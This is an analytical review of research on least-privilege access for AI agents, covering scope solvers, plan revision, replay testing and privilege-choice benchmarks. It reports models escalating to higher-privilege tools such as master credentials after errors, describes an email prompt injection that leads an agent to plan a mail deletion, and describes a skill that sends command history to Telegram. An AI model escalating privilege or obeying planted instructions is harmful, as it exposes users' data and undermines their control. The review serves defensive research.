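However, the message doesn't contain the company's rule. Another company may announce meetings by email because its contractors never open the chat. The same request from an employee there would need different permissions, and a classifier trained at the first company would choose the wrong ones. Software can determine the right permissions from the request and the company's rules together. Where there is no rule, it will follow its labellers' usual choice, which may be a sensible default for announcing a meeting.

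That default is less safe for an unusual request, such as one to investigate an outage, where the agent can't predict at the start what it will have to open. A classifier could still remove the permissions that no reasonable plan would use, and these probably make up most of the access that Noyan's system took away. To choose among the remaining permissions, the system needs the agent's plan for the job.

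## Does fixing a plan make the minimum well defined?

Suppose that before acting, the assistant writes a plan to look up the review in the calendar and then post the date in the team chat. The plan is in effect a short program. Anyone can list the operations it uses, much as an analyst can by reading an Android app's code, and it no longer matters where else the date might be.

The reply works for this plan. Each step fails without its own permission, so the two permissions are the least set for the plan, even though the task as a whole has no least set. The same holds for any fixed sequence of operations, provided that services offer a separate permission for each operation and the agent follows the sequence to the end. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) defines a fixed plan strictly enough to fit this case, as one whose remaining steps don't change when a step fails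 or returns something unexpected. In practice, though, services bundle operations into scopes, and agents revise their plans.

### How MiniScope chooses a grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The agent starts with no access. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan, which is a graph of tool calls and the data that passes between them. A solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers all the calls, taking into account what the agent already holds. If the agent needs a new scope, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the session or always.

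The agent then receives a session token instead of the user's real credentials. A checker intercepts every call and forwards it with the real credentials only if the approved scopes cover it. An agent allowed only to read mail would get an error if it tried to delete a message. The checker does not compare calls with the plan, so the agent could still open messages it never planned to open.

The solver relies on the services' public documentation, which lists the scopes that authorize each method (one operation that a service offers to other software). It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, with a scope placed above another if it allows all the same methods and more. For each service, it then solves an integer program, which can be written as:

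minimise Σ_*v* cost(*v*) · *x*_*v*

subject to Σ_*v* *a*_*iv* · *x*_*v* ≥ 1 for every call *i* in the plan

- *v* is one of the scopes the service offers.
- *x*_*v* is 1 if the grant includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The program is called an integer program because *x*_*v* can't be a fraction.
- cost(*v*) is a number for how much access the scope gives. Zhu and colleagues base it on how many methods the scope allows.
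- *a*_*iv* is 1 if scope *v* authorizes call *i*, and 0 otherwise. A scope authorizes a call if the documentation lists that scope, or any scope below it in the hierarchy, for the call.

The first line adds up the weights of the selected scopes, and the second requires at least one selected scope for each call. This is a weighted form of the set cover problem that Chen and Crampton connected with roles.

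### One plan with two minimal grants

Not every method has a single narrowest scope. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized by scopes on more than one branch of the hierarchy. For example, either of two read-only scopes is enough to read a calendar's basic details. If every method had a single narrowest scope, software could do without a solver and simply combine the narrowest scopes for each call.

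Suppose a plan for scheduling the review has two calls, one to look up an event and one to check when colleagues are free. Scope A allows the event lookup and two other methods for reading events. Scope B, which has no methods in common with A, allows the availability check and two related methods. Scope C allows both calls and also lets the agent delete events and share the calendar with other people.

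| Grant | Methods allowed | Cost by counting methods | Cost if C is rated 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Counting the methods selects C. A company that worries more about deleting and sharing than about reading might give C a cost of 7, which would select A and B together, and a cost of 6 would produce a tie. Both grants (A with B, and C alone) are minimal and neither contains the other, so this plan has no least set among the available scopes. Zhu and colleagues let developers and users supply their own costs and leave the choice of a good cost model to other research.

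Counting methods can also mislead because the program adds up scopes one at a time, so it counts a method twice if two selected scopes both allow it. If A and B each allowed three methods and had two in common, they would allow four methods together but be counted as six, and the solver would instead select a single scope that allowed five.

The count also doesn't reflect whose data a method can access. Google has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events the user owns. Both allow the same methods, so they have the same place in MiniScope's hierarchy, but only the second would reveal the employee's medical appointments.

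### Tests on ten services

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and Zoom, with about 2,600 requests written by a language model. For comparison, they gave five models the same plans and lists of scopes, and asked each model to choose scopes under least privilege. The three proprietary models, GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave optimal answers 70% to 83% of the time. The two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so 20% to 34% of the time. All five are now old, and newer models may do better.

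The proprietary models' grants usually worked but allowed more methods than the solver's. GPT 5's allowed 3% to 12% more on average, depending on the type of task. The models made few mistakes on services such as Dropbox, where each method has one scope, and many more on Google's services, where there is a real choice of scopes.

"Optimal" here means having the lowest total by MiniScope's count of methods. A model that chose A and B over C because C can delete events would count as over-privileged, although a security officer might well agree with its choice. Some of the gap between the models and the solver could therefore come from differences in how they weigh permissions.

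Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to compare the scopes that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the actions those connectors offered. Six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 were enough, so it could have modified and deleted mail even though it advertised only the ability to read it. The calculation is most convincing here because a connector, like an Android app, has a fixed list of actions.

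MiniScope increased running time by between 1% and about 7%, not counting the time users took to answer. Tasks that spanned several services averaged 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 4.91 without it, and 20.50 when GPT 5 chose the scopes.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with four types of user to estimate how often users would have to answer prompts. Users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their type. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether users would grow tired of the prompts and approve them unread. One simulated user always chose "Always allow", so it had to answer only a few early prompts. After that, the agent permanently held every scope it had needed.

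### The agent writes its own plan

The solver takes the plan as given, but the plan comes from the agent whose access MiniScope is meant to limit. Zhu and colleagues don't trust the agent, and they give the example of a user who asks it to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets read-only access and opens the email, which contains planted instructions to add a step to the plan that deletes the email after the reply. The agent does so. The solver then computes the permissions needed to send and delete mail, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The attack fails only if the user refuses this request.

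MiniScope guarantees that every call it forwards falls within the scopes the user has approved, whatever the agent plans. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't show that the task needed those scopes.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes checking the plan as well. The user or a trusted service approves a structured contract for the task that sets out the permitted effects, the resource limits and the conditions that must never arise. The agent can then add or replace a subgoal only by submitting evidence that the new plan stays within the contract.

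In one example, an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment may select unreviewed code, record a review and direct live traffic to the code, but it must not direct live traffic to code that nobody has reviewed. An agent that skips the review uses only permitted operations, and one fewer than an agent that follows the rule, so a solver looking for the smallest grant would give it less access. No set of permissions can express the rule, because the rule depends on what the agent has already done.

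Zhu and Wang tested their system on 96 cases. It prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 cases where the plan had drifted from the contract, and it completed all 48 acceptable cases. But the contracts use a fixed vocabulary, and the system doesn't derive them from ordinary language. Someone must decide what the task allows before the agent starts planning, which remains difficult when the request is vague.

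### When the plan changes

Many agents have no complete plan to submit. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that write a whole plan based only on the request and agents that choose each action after seeing the results so far. The second approach is common because it handles surprises better. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an agent that planned everything in advance stopped early more often and reached a final answer less often than a step-by-step agent. Full plans still suit some jobs, such as publishing through a web form, where the agent can check the whole sequence before it starts.

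In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that agents in changing environments often have to revise both their plans and their permissions. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address in its plan no longer works because the service has moved. An agent that can't change its plan may repeat the failing call forever. In another of their examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The evidence turns out to be in a log on the production system, and the agent can't tell which files to examine or change until it has read the log, so nobody could have listed those files at the start.

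A plan can handle some surprises with branches, such as "if the calendar doesn't have the date, search the mailbox". The smallest grant that covers every branch includes the mailbox, even though a run that finds the date in the calendar never uses it. Xiang and colleagues add that nobody can list every possible error in a task like debugging, and that an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to choose the branch. They also think existing tests make fixed plans look better than they are. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for agents under attack, only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy.

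When the plan changes, MiniScope solves the program again. It sets *x*_*v* to 1 for every scope the agent already holds, then finds the lowest-cost addition. The result can depend on the order in which calls are added to the plan. Take scopes A, B and C again, with costs of 3, 3 and 4, and suppose the agent at first plans only to look up the event. The solver selects A. The event isn't there, so the agent adds a call to check when colleagues are free. Adding B costs 3 and adding C costs 4, so the solver adds B, for a total cost of 6. If the agent had submitted both calls together, it would have received C alone, at a cost of 4.

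Permissions can also outlast their use. If the agent gives up on the calendar and turns to the mailbox, it may keep its calendar access until the session ends, or indefinitely if the user chose "Always allow". Parkinson and colleagues propose that extra permissions should expire after a set time and that agents should be able to return them early, so that access falls back to a small baseline. In their example, an agent repairing a failed software build starts with read access, requests write access six minutes later, and returns both six minutes after that. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have kept write access open more than three times as long.

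Returning a permission doesn't erase what the agent has read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore record the kinds of access an agent has had during a session. An agent that has read private data can't later combine it with untrusted input and a channel to the outside, even if its permission to read the data has expired.

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend granting tools one step at a time. A planner, which may need no tools, writes the plan, and a separate executor receives only the tool for the current step. For the product review, the executor would have only the calendar, then only the chat. Instructions planted in a calendar entry couldn't make it post anything while it was reading the calendar, though the planted text might still end up in the later post. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is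 too rigid if the plan is flawed and the system can't revise it.

### Access needed to form a plan

A planner without tools can write "look up the review in the calendar" because people usually put reviews there, but it can't check whether this one is there. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization for such cases. The user or organisation first approves limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing access, and must request any further permission separately. They note that choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out.

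Staging can greatly reduce exposure. In the earlier example, where the calendar has the date 90% of the time and the mailbox 80%, an agent with access to both succeeds 98% of the time. An agent that starts with the calendar and requests the mailbox only when the calendar fails succeeds just as often, but it gets access to the mailbox in only 10% of tasks. Those tasks require an extra approval.

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when the calendar has failed. If the calendar shows an old date, the agent will stop there and never read the email that rescheduled the review.

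Each stage has a definite minimum, because "look in the calendar" is a short fixed plan. But the procedure doesn't determine where to look first. An agent that began with the mailbox would need the calendar in 20% of tasks, and each of its stages would be just as minimal.

Exploration also exposes the agent to text that could shape its next request for access. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a separate model judge proposed changes from a structured description, without seeing the raw emails or web pages. This gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the decision, but they concede it can't provide a complete formal guarantee.

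### Replaying a task without one action

Another way to find out whether a task needed an action is to run the task again without that action. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One real skill, "deep-work", records a user's work sessions and charts them. To show the last seven days, it only has to read local records and draw the chart, but it also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect and send out details of the computer and its command history.

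SkillScope maps the skill's actions, picks out suspicious ones and generates user requests that would trigger them. It then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the suspicious action removed or disabled. Wu and colleagues define an unnecessary action as follows:

Unnec_*σ*(*a*, *p*) = CorePres_*p*(*τ*, *τ*′) ∧ GoalSat_*p*(*τ*, *τ*′)

Here *σ* is the skill, *a* the action, *p* the user's request, *τ* the record of the normal run and *τ*′ the record of the run without the action. CorePres is true if the run without the action keeps the main steps and outside effects that the request requires, and GoalSat is true if it still achieves the user's goal. The symbol ∧ means that both must hold. A language model makes both judgments. SkillScope counts an action as over-privileged if it is unnecessary in this sense or if the request doesn't authorize it.

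Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which had over-privileged actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. When a language model judged which actions were necessary without seeing any runs, the system found only 82 and wrongly flagged 25. SkillScope flagged 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces as over-privileged. A manual check of a sample suggested that about 94% of these flags were correct.

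An action that one request doesn't need may be essential to another. When Wu and colleagues removed the over-privileged actions from the skills, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead allowed each action only when a request called for it, agents completed all 249.

Replay provides evidence that reading a plan can't, but it tests only one action at a time. If a skill finds the same date in both the calendar and the mailbox, replay makes each lookup seem unnecessary, although the skill needs one of them. Replay can also make an action seem necessary when it isn't. The rest of the skill stays the same, so a task may fail without the action even though a different approach would have worked. Wu and colleagues also note that agents can behave differently from one run to the next, which makes individual comparisons less reliable.

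### An exact minimum for an intrusive plan

Suppose the assistant submits a different plan for the product review, which is to search the mailbox for the date and then email the six direct reports. The solver finds the narrowest mail scopes that allow this, the employee approves them, and the checker blocks everything else. A replay would probably confirm that the plan needs both the search and the email. The grant is the exact minimum for this plan, but a plan that used the calendar and the chat would have exposed less.

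MiniScope's solver could not choose the calendar and the chat instead, because it chooses only among scopes that cover the calls in the submitted plan. Zhou and Zhang observe that even an exact optimizer can grant more than the task requires if it starts from an unnecessarily intrusive plan.

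## Can the plan needing the least access be picked out?

A system could avoid the email-only plan for the product review by comparing it with other plans before granting any permissions. On this view, the task's minimum is the set of permissions used by the least intrusive plan that can do the task adequately.

Neither the email-only set of permissions nor the calendar-and-chat set contains the other, so a list of each plan's permissions isn't enough to tell which plan needs less access. Somebody has to judge that reading private mail exposes more than reading a calendar.

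### Adequate plans within a grant

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should govern the choice of plan as well as the permissions a plan receives. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes those records locally. Another retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. If both reports would be accurate and complete enough, the task doesn't require the broader dataset or the disclosure to an outside service, even though the hosted plan might need every one of its permissions.

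They describe the choice as a search for a plan *π* that meets two conditions:

*π* ∈ Π_*q*(*g*) and *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

- Π_*q*(*g*) is the set of candidate plans that achieve the user's goal *g* at or above the quality threshold *q*.
- *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires.
- *G* is the current grant.

If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access, disclosure, running cost and user effort each involves. If none qualifies, the system can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a more limited result or ask for clarification.

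The two conditions exclude some plans but don't rank the rest. If the employee has already granted all four permissions, the email-only plan passes along with the others. If the grant covers only the calendar and the chat, the email-only plan fails, but then whoever set the grant has already made the choice. Choosing the plan therefore depends mostly on comparing the access each one needs, and Zhou and Zhang concede that this comparison may not produce a winner. One plan may need sensitive local access while another discloses data to an outside service, and organisations with different policies could reasonably disagree about which is worse. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang would have the system return a set of adequate plans and explain the trade-offs.

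### Planning around a policy

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia, an agent that looks for plans within fixed rules. Prudentia treats text from sources such as emails and web pages as untrusted. Once it has read such text, it generally needs a person's approval for actions that change something. Software outside the model enforces this rule and hides untrusted text behind placeholders, which the agent can pass between tools without reading the text.

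Earlier agents of this kind are not given the rules when they plan, and the software blocks any call that breaks one. Prudentia is given the rule for each tool and the labels on its data. Before it opens a placeholder, it has to explain why and list the calls it plans to make next. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job separately.

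On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia running on GPT-5 completed 72.7% of tasks without any human approval. FIDES, which enforces the same rules but doesn't show them to its planner, completed 57.1%. With unlimited approvals the two were nearly equal, at 80.0% and 78.9%, so Prudentia's advantage came from planning with knowledge of the rules rather than from being better at the tasks. The advantage reversed on the older GPT-4o, where Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval and FIDES completed 50.3%.

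Prudentia looks for plans that comply with a policy, not for the plan with the least access. Its policy always permits calls that only read, so searching the mailbox counts against a plan only if the text the agent opens would restrict a later action. Kolluri and colleagues point out that an agent can't know in advance how the software will label a tool's result. Even a planner that knows every rule must therefore guess which plans will comply.

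### Do agents choose the narrower tool?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of the choice, in which a single tool does the whole task. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that also reaches email and files. The paper's benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, databases and infrastructure. Each scenario offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task.

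For a task *x*, let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of tool *t*, and let *U*_*i*(*x*) be the sufficient tools that the agent has not ruled out by step *i*. Choosing a tool *t*_*h* at that step is over-privileged if

∃ *t*_*ℓ* ∈ *U*_*i*(*x*) with *p*(*t*_*ℓ*) < *p*(*t*_*h*)

An agent makes this mistake when it uses a higher-privilege tool even though a lower-privilege one would have worked. It can do this with its first choice or after a setback, so the simulated lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. The agent fails a scenario if, within five turns, it uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all the lower-privilege ones.

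Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. The worst were two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%. Newer models may do even better.

Errors greatly increased the failures. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to such a tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and less likely to choose tools that affected more people or resources than the task involved.

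General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. On one small model, an existing method cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues did better by training models specifically to avoid such choices. They showed models worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and distinguished temporary errors from real limitations. They then used reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for finishing with a lower-privilege tool and the heaviest penalty for escalating without trying one. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed by about 1% at most.

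The failures are real mistakes, because a narrower tool was available and would have worked. But Yang and colleagues designed the scenarios that way. Two language models rated whether each tool was sufficient based on the descriptions, and a tool was kept only if both rated it sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool couldn't do the task or the difference in privilege was ambiguous. ToolPrivBench therefore measures how agents choose when it is clear which tools are sufficient and which of them has less privilege. It doesn't measure how often real tasks are that clear, and it leaves out tasks that need several tools together.

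In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents choose one of 20 skills, each with a privilege level from 0 to 4. The correct answer was the sufficient skill with the lowest level. Ten models chose too broad a skill, or none at all, for 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 requests. The prompt did not mention least privilege, so the results measure the models' default behavior rather than what they can do when asked.

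A second *FORTIS* test had agents choose a set of tools for a skill they had already received. The best set has the lowest maximum privilege level and, among sets with that level, the fewest tools. Two sets can tie under this rule, but the scoring accepts only one, so an agent that chose the other would count as over-privileged.

### Showing agents the ranking

Agents may choose badly because nobody tells them which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026) tested this by running eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios under five conditions. In some conditions, each tool's description ended with a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.

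In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel workflow and have access scores of 3 or 4. Other tools include one that writes directly to the employee database, with a score of 8, and one that uses master credentials to change every company directory, with a score of 9.

In this experiment, the first call to each lower-privilege tool failed and a second call succeeded. Under the original scoring, an agent passes if it tries all three lower-privilege tools once and then escalates, even though retrying any of them would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted safe completions, in which the agent finished without using a higher-privilege tool. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions rose the most.

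| Information given to the agent | Escalated before trying every lower-privilege tool | Used a higher-privilege tool at any point | Completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant labels (response time) | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

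Privilege labels alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's early escalation by 19.3 percentage points, more than for any other model. But its late escalation rose by 15.1 points, so most of the drop was only delay. The instruction raised safe completion much more than the labels did, probably because it told agents to retry tools at the same privilege level before moving up. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B either didn't finish or used more privilege than necessary in almost half of the scenarios.

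Other models reacted differently. GPT-5.2 did best with the instruction alone, completing 68.9% of scenarios safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in only 1.5% of scenarios without any help, but it usually reported the errors and stopped, so it completed 19.9%. Many users would prefer an agent that stops to one that resorts to master credentials. For Llama-3.1-8B, privilege labels lowered early escalation from 12.9% to 3.9%, but completion also fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because the model often called tools that didn't exist.

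The irrelevant labels didn't meaningfully reduce early escalation for any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege and not just to longer descriptions. That information separated lower-privilege from higher-privilege tools perfectly in every scenario, which a company's own labels might not do.

Assigning the labels also took judgement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them, and an independent person who rated 150 of the tools chose the same class for 82% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tool that changes data counts as administering the system. Small errors may not matter much, since two small models kept most of the benefit when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. The same result suggests that an agent will also follow a wrong label.

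### Putting a price on a plan

Parkinson and colleagues, in their separate proposal for elastic least privilege, would charge agents for the access they hold. The idea is older than AI agents. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for intelligence staff. One token would represent the risk of giving an average cleared person one document for one day.

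An elastic agent pays nothing for its small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most permissions it can acquire without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent leases further permissions temporarily, paying from a budget that refills over time. Before choosing a tool, it sees the tool's marginal cost, which is how much the tool would add to its running costs given the permissions it already holds, and what its unused permissions are costing. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of permissions regardless of price.

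The calculation for the agent that repairs a failed software build adds up the weights of its permissions (1 for reading and 3 for writing) and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − *φ*). *φ* is the fraction of the forbidden combination (untrusted input, sensitive data and an outgoing channel) already present in the session. The agent has already seen untrusted input, so *φ* is 1/3, the multiplier is 1.5 and reading the code comes to 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds an outgoing channel, which raises *φ* to 2/3 and the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together come to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. A penalty for repeated requests raises this to about 14.

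An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for six minutes accumulates 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. An agent that requests both at the start and holds them for 20 minutes accumulates 20 × 12 = 240. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them in a working system.

Much of the difference comes from the assumed 20 minutes. If the second agent also finished in 12 minutes and returned its permissions, its total would be 144. Both agents use the same two permissions, so the example compares the timing of access, not plans that need different access.

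The same weights could be used to rank different plans, but the ranking would depend on the values chosen. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute values are arbitrary and reply that "their ordering need not be". That is reasonable for single operations, since changing a folder is usually more dangerous than reading it, but it doesn't extend to whole plans. If reading a folder has a weight of 1 and writing to one has a weight of 3, a plan that reads four folders has a higher total than a plan that writes to one. If writing has a weight of 5, the plan that reads four folders has the lower total, even though writing ranks above reading in both cases.

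Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give whole plans a score, and their software prefers the plan with the lowest:

score(*π*) = Σ *c*_*i* + *λ* Σ *r*_*i*

Each tool has a cost *c*_*i*, set to 1 in the experiments, and a risk *r*_*i*. The risk is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. The operator sets *λ*, the weight on risk, according to how cautious the system should be. If one step with risk 4 would achieve the same as five steps with risk 0, the short plan scores 1 + 4*λ* and the long plan scores 5. The software therefore chooses the safer, longer plan only if *λ* is above 1.

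Iyer and Babu suggest 2 as the default for *λ*, which works here. But one high-risk step then scores 9 and four reversible changes score 12, so the software would send an email rather than make four edits that the user could undo. The distinction that matters most for the product review is between looking in the calendar and searching the mailbox, and the score can't distinguish them because both only read.

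### Plans nobody has considered

An agent can compare only the plans it has found, and it may not find the one that needs the least access. The number of possible plans multiplies with each step that has alternatives, and agents can also reorder steps or invent new ones. An agent may, for example, compare several ways of searching for a date and never consider asking the person who organised the review.

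An incomplete list of plans is still useful, because one better plan is enough to show that a proposed plan involves more access than the task needs. If an agent proposes searching the mailbox for a date and a colleague points out that the date is in the calendar, nobody needs to examine other plans to see that the mailbox search is unnecessary. But proving that the calendar plan is the least intrusive would require ruling out every other possible plan.

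### When has a narrower plan failed?

A plan that needs less access is better only if it works, and an agent often has to try it to find out. ToolPrivBench's definition depends on which tools the agent has "ruled out", but it doesn't give a general rule for how many errors are enough to rule a tool out. Every lower-privilege tool in the benchmark can do the job, so an agent is right to keep trying them. In real work, an agent doesn't know whether the lower-privilege tools can do the job.

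Suppose there is a 10% chance that a calendar tool can't do the job at all, and that each call to a tool that can do it has an independent 20% chance of returning an error. After one error, the chance that the tool can't do the job is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. It is about 74% after two errors and 93% after three. Moving to the mailbox looks hasty after one error and reasonable after three. Whether two are enough depends on how urgent the announcement is and how sensitive the mailbox is.

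Trying again can also do harm. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a purchase request that times out. The shop may have already processed the order, so repeating the request could buy the item twice. And an agent that tries a narrow plan before switching to a broad one has used the access of both, which may be more than the broad plan alone required.

### Condemning a plan without weights

An organisation can rule out some plans without reducing access to a single number. Suppose it rates every plan on *k* measures, *r*_1 to *r*_*k*, with higher values meaning more access. It can then call a plan *π* clearly excessive if there is another adequate plan *π*′ such that

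*r*_*i*(*π*′) ≤ *r*_*i*(*π*) for every *i*, and *r*_*j*(*π*′) < *r*_*j*(*π*) for at least one *j*

For the product review, the employee's company might compare plans by the privacy of the information the agent can read and the number of people it could message. The mailbox is more private than the calendar, and email reaches more people than the team chat. By these measures, all three alternatives to the calendar-and-chat plan are clearly excessive.

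If outside contractors read the chat, the company might also measure how many outsiders would see the announcement. Chat is worse on that measure and email is worse on reach, so neither channel is better on every measure. The two plans that search the mailbox are still excessive, because each could use the calendar instead and keep the same channel. The rule therefore eliminates half the plans, and the company still has to choose between chat and email.

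Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, detect excess access while an agent works by rating each action from 0 to 1 on separate measures for changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, touching sensitive data, having broad effects and leaving lasting changes. They then compare the highest value on each measure with an allowance that reviewers have set for the task. Restraint on one measure can't make up for excess on another, so if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, editing a file is excessive even if the agent stays within every other allowance.

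Tu and Tu trained a small Qwen model with these ratings. In tests, it succeeded without a reportable excess in 98.5% of runs, up from 64.4% before training. They had chosen it as the best of three trained versions. On a smaller set of tasks, it scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%.

A fixed allowance is less suitable when adequate plans need different kinds of access. Suppose one adequate plan for Zhou and Zhang's report reads sensitive files and sends nothing out, while another sends harmless records to an outside service. An allowance that permits both plans must be high for both sensitive data and outside contact, so it also permits a plan that sends the sensitive files to the outside service. Comparing whole plans rules out this third plan, because it needs more access than either of the other two.

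Adding measures also makes it harder to pick out a winner. With one measure, any two plans either tie or have a winner. If every permission has its own measure, a plan is clearly excessive only when it uses everything another adequate plan uses and something more, so none of the four minimal sets for the product review could be ruled out. If the measures were unrelated, one of two plans would beat the other on every measure half the time with two measures, but only one time in 32 with six. Real measures agree more often than that, as Xu's four did for most competing pairs of grants.

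A partial ranking, without exact weights, is therefore enough to rule out the worst choices, such as using master credentials to change one employee's manager. Such a ranking can't decide between reading sensitive files locally and sending less sensitive ones to an outside service. That choice is up to whoever is responsible for the data. When a system asks that person to approve more access, Zhou and Zhang recommend that it explain what the access would permit and whether a less intrusive plan exists.

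## Does confirming the request with the user settle it?

The assistant could ask the employee. The employee has authority over the task, so if they confirm that the assistant should read the calendar and post in the team chat, on this view the task needs those two permissions, without a classifier having to guess them or anyone having to rank the alternatives.

Asking can also settle something the employee hasn't yet decided, such as whether "my team" includes the two new contractors.

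### Meaning, plan or permissions

An employee who says yes may be confirming the meaning of the request, the plan, or the permissions. The meaning is that the review already has a date and the six direct reports should hear the date today. The plan is to look in the calendar and then post in the chat. Confirming the permissions could mean agreeing, in a dialog box, that the assistant may read the calendar.

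| The employee confirms | What this settles | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning | Which outcome counts as doing the task | The source, the channel and how often the agent must succeed |
| The plan | The source, the channel and the order of steps | Who is on the team, and whether another plan needs less access |
| The permissions | What the agent may do | What the employee meant, and which plan the agent will follow |

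Confirming the request settles which interpretation the user meant, but the product review task still has nine sufficient permission sets, four of which are minimal. Confirmation also leaves the quality threshold open. For example, an employee who confirms that they want the team to know the date hasn't said whether the assistant should search the mailbox in case the organiser moved the review.

If the employee confirms a plan, the assistant no longer chooses between routes, and the plan has a single smallest set of permissions if the services' scopes are narrow enough. The employee also accepts the plan's chance of success, probably without knowing what it is. Confirming the permissions settles which ones the assistant gets and very little else. If the employee approves all four, the assistant can still misread the message and choose any of the routes.

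Asking the employee what the request means is often worthwhile. In the earlier example, one message in five meant scheduling, so the narrow grant had an expected loss of 0.2*f* and the wide grant 1.6*u*. Suppose answering a question is a loss of *c* to the employee and always settles the meaning. Asking then beats both grants when *c* is less than both 0.2*f* and 1.6*u*, which is easy to satisfy if the question takes five seconds. But the assistant has to notice the ambiguity before it can ask.

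### The questions agents don't ask

Huang and colleagues measured how agents handle different gaps in a request, and estimated how much the agents would gain from having their questions answered. *AM-Bench* has 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, writing a sales report and finding times for a meeting. Each task has a full version and six weakened versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, such as which records to use, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may open or change.

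Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) each attempted every version of every task three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Programs counted a run as successful only if the agent completed the task and complied with the constraints of the full version, including any that the agent hadn't seen. The last column of the table gives Huang and colleagues' estimate of success if users had answered the agents' questions.

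| Version of the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked the user | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
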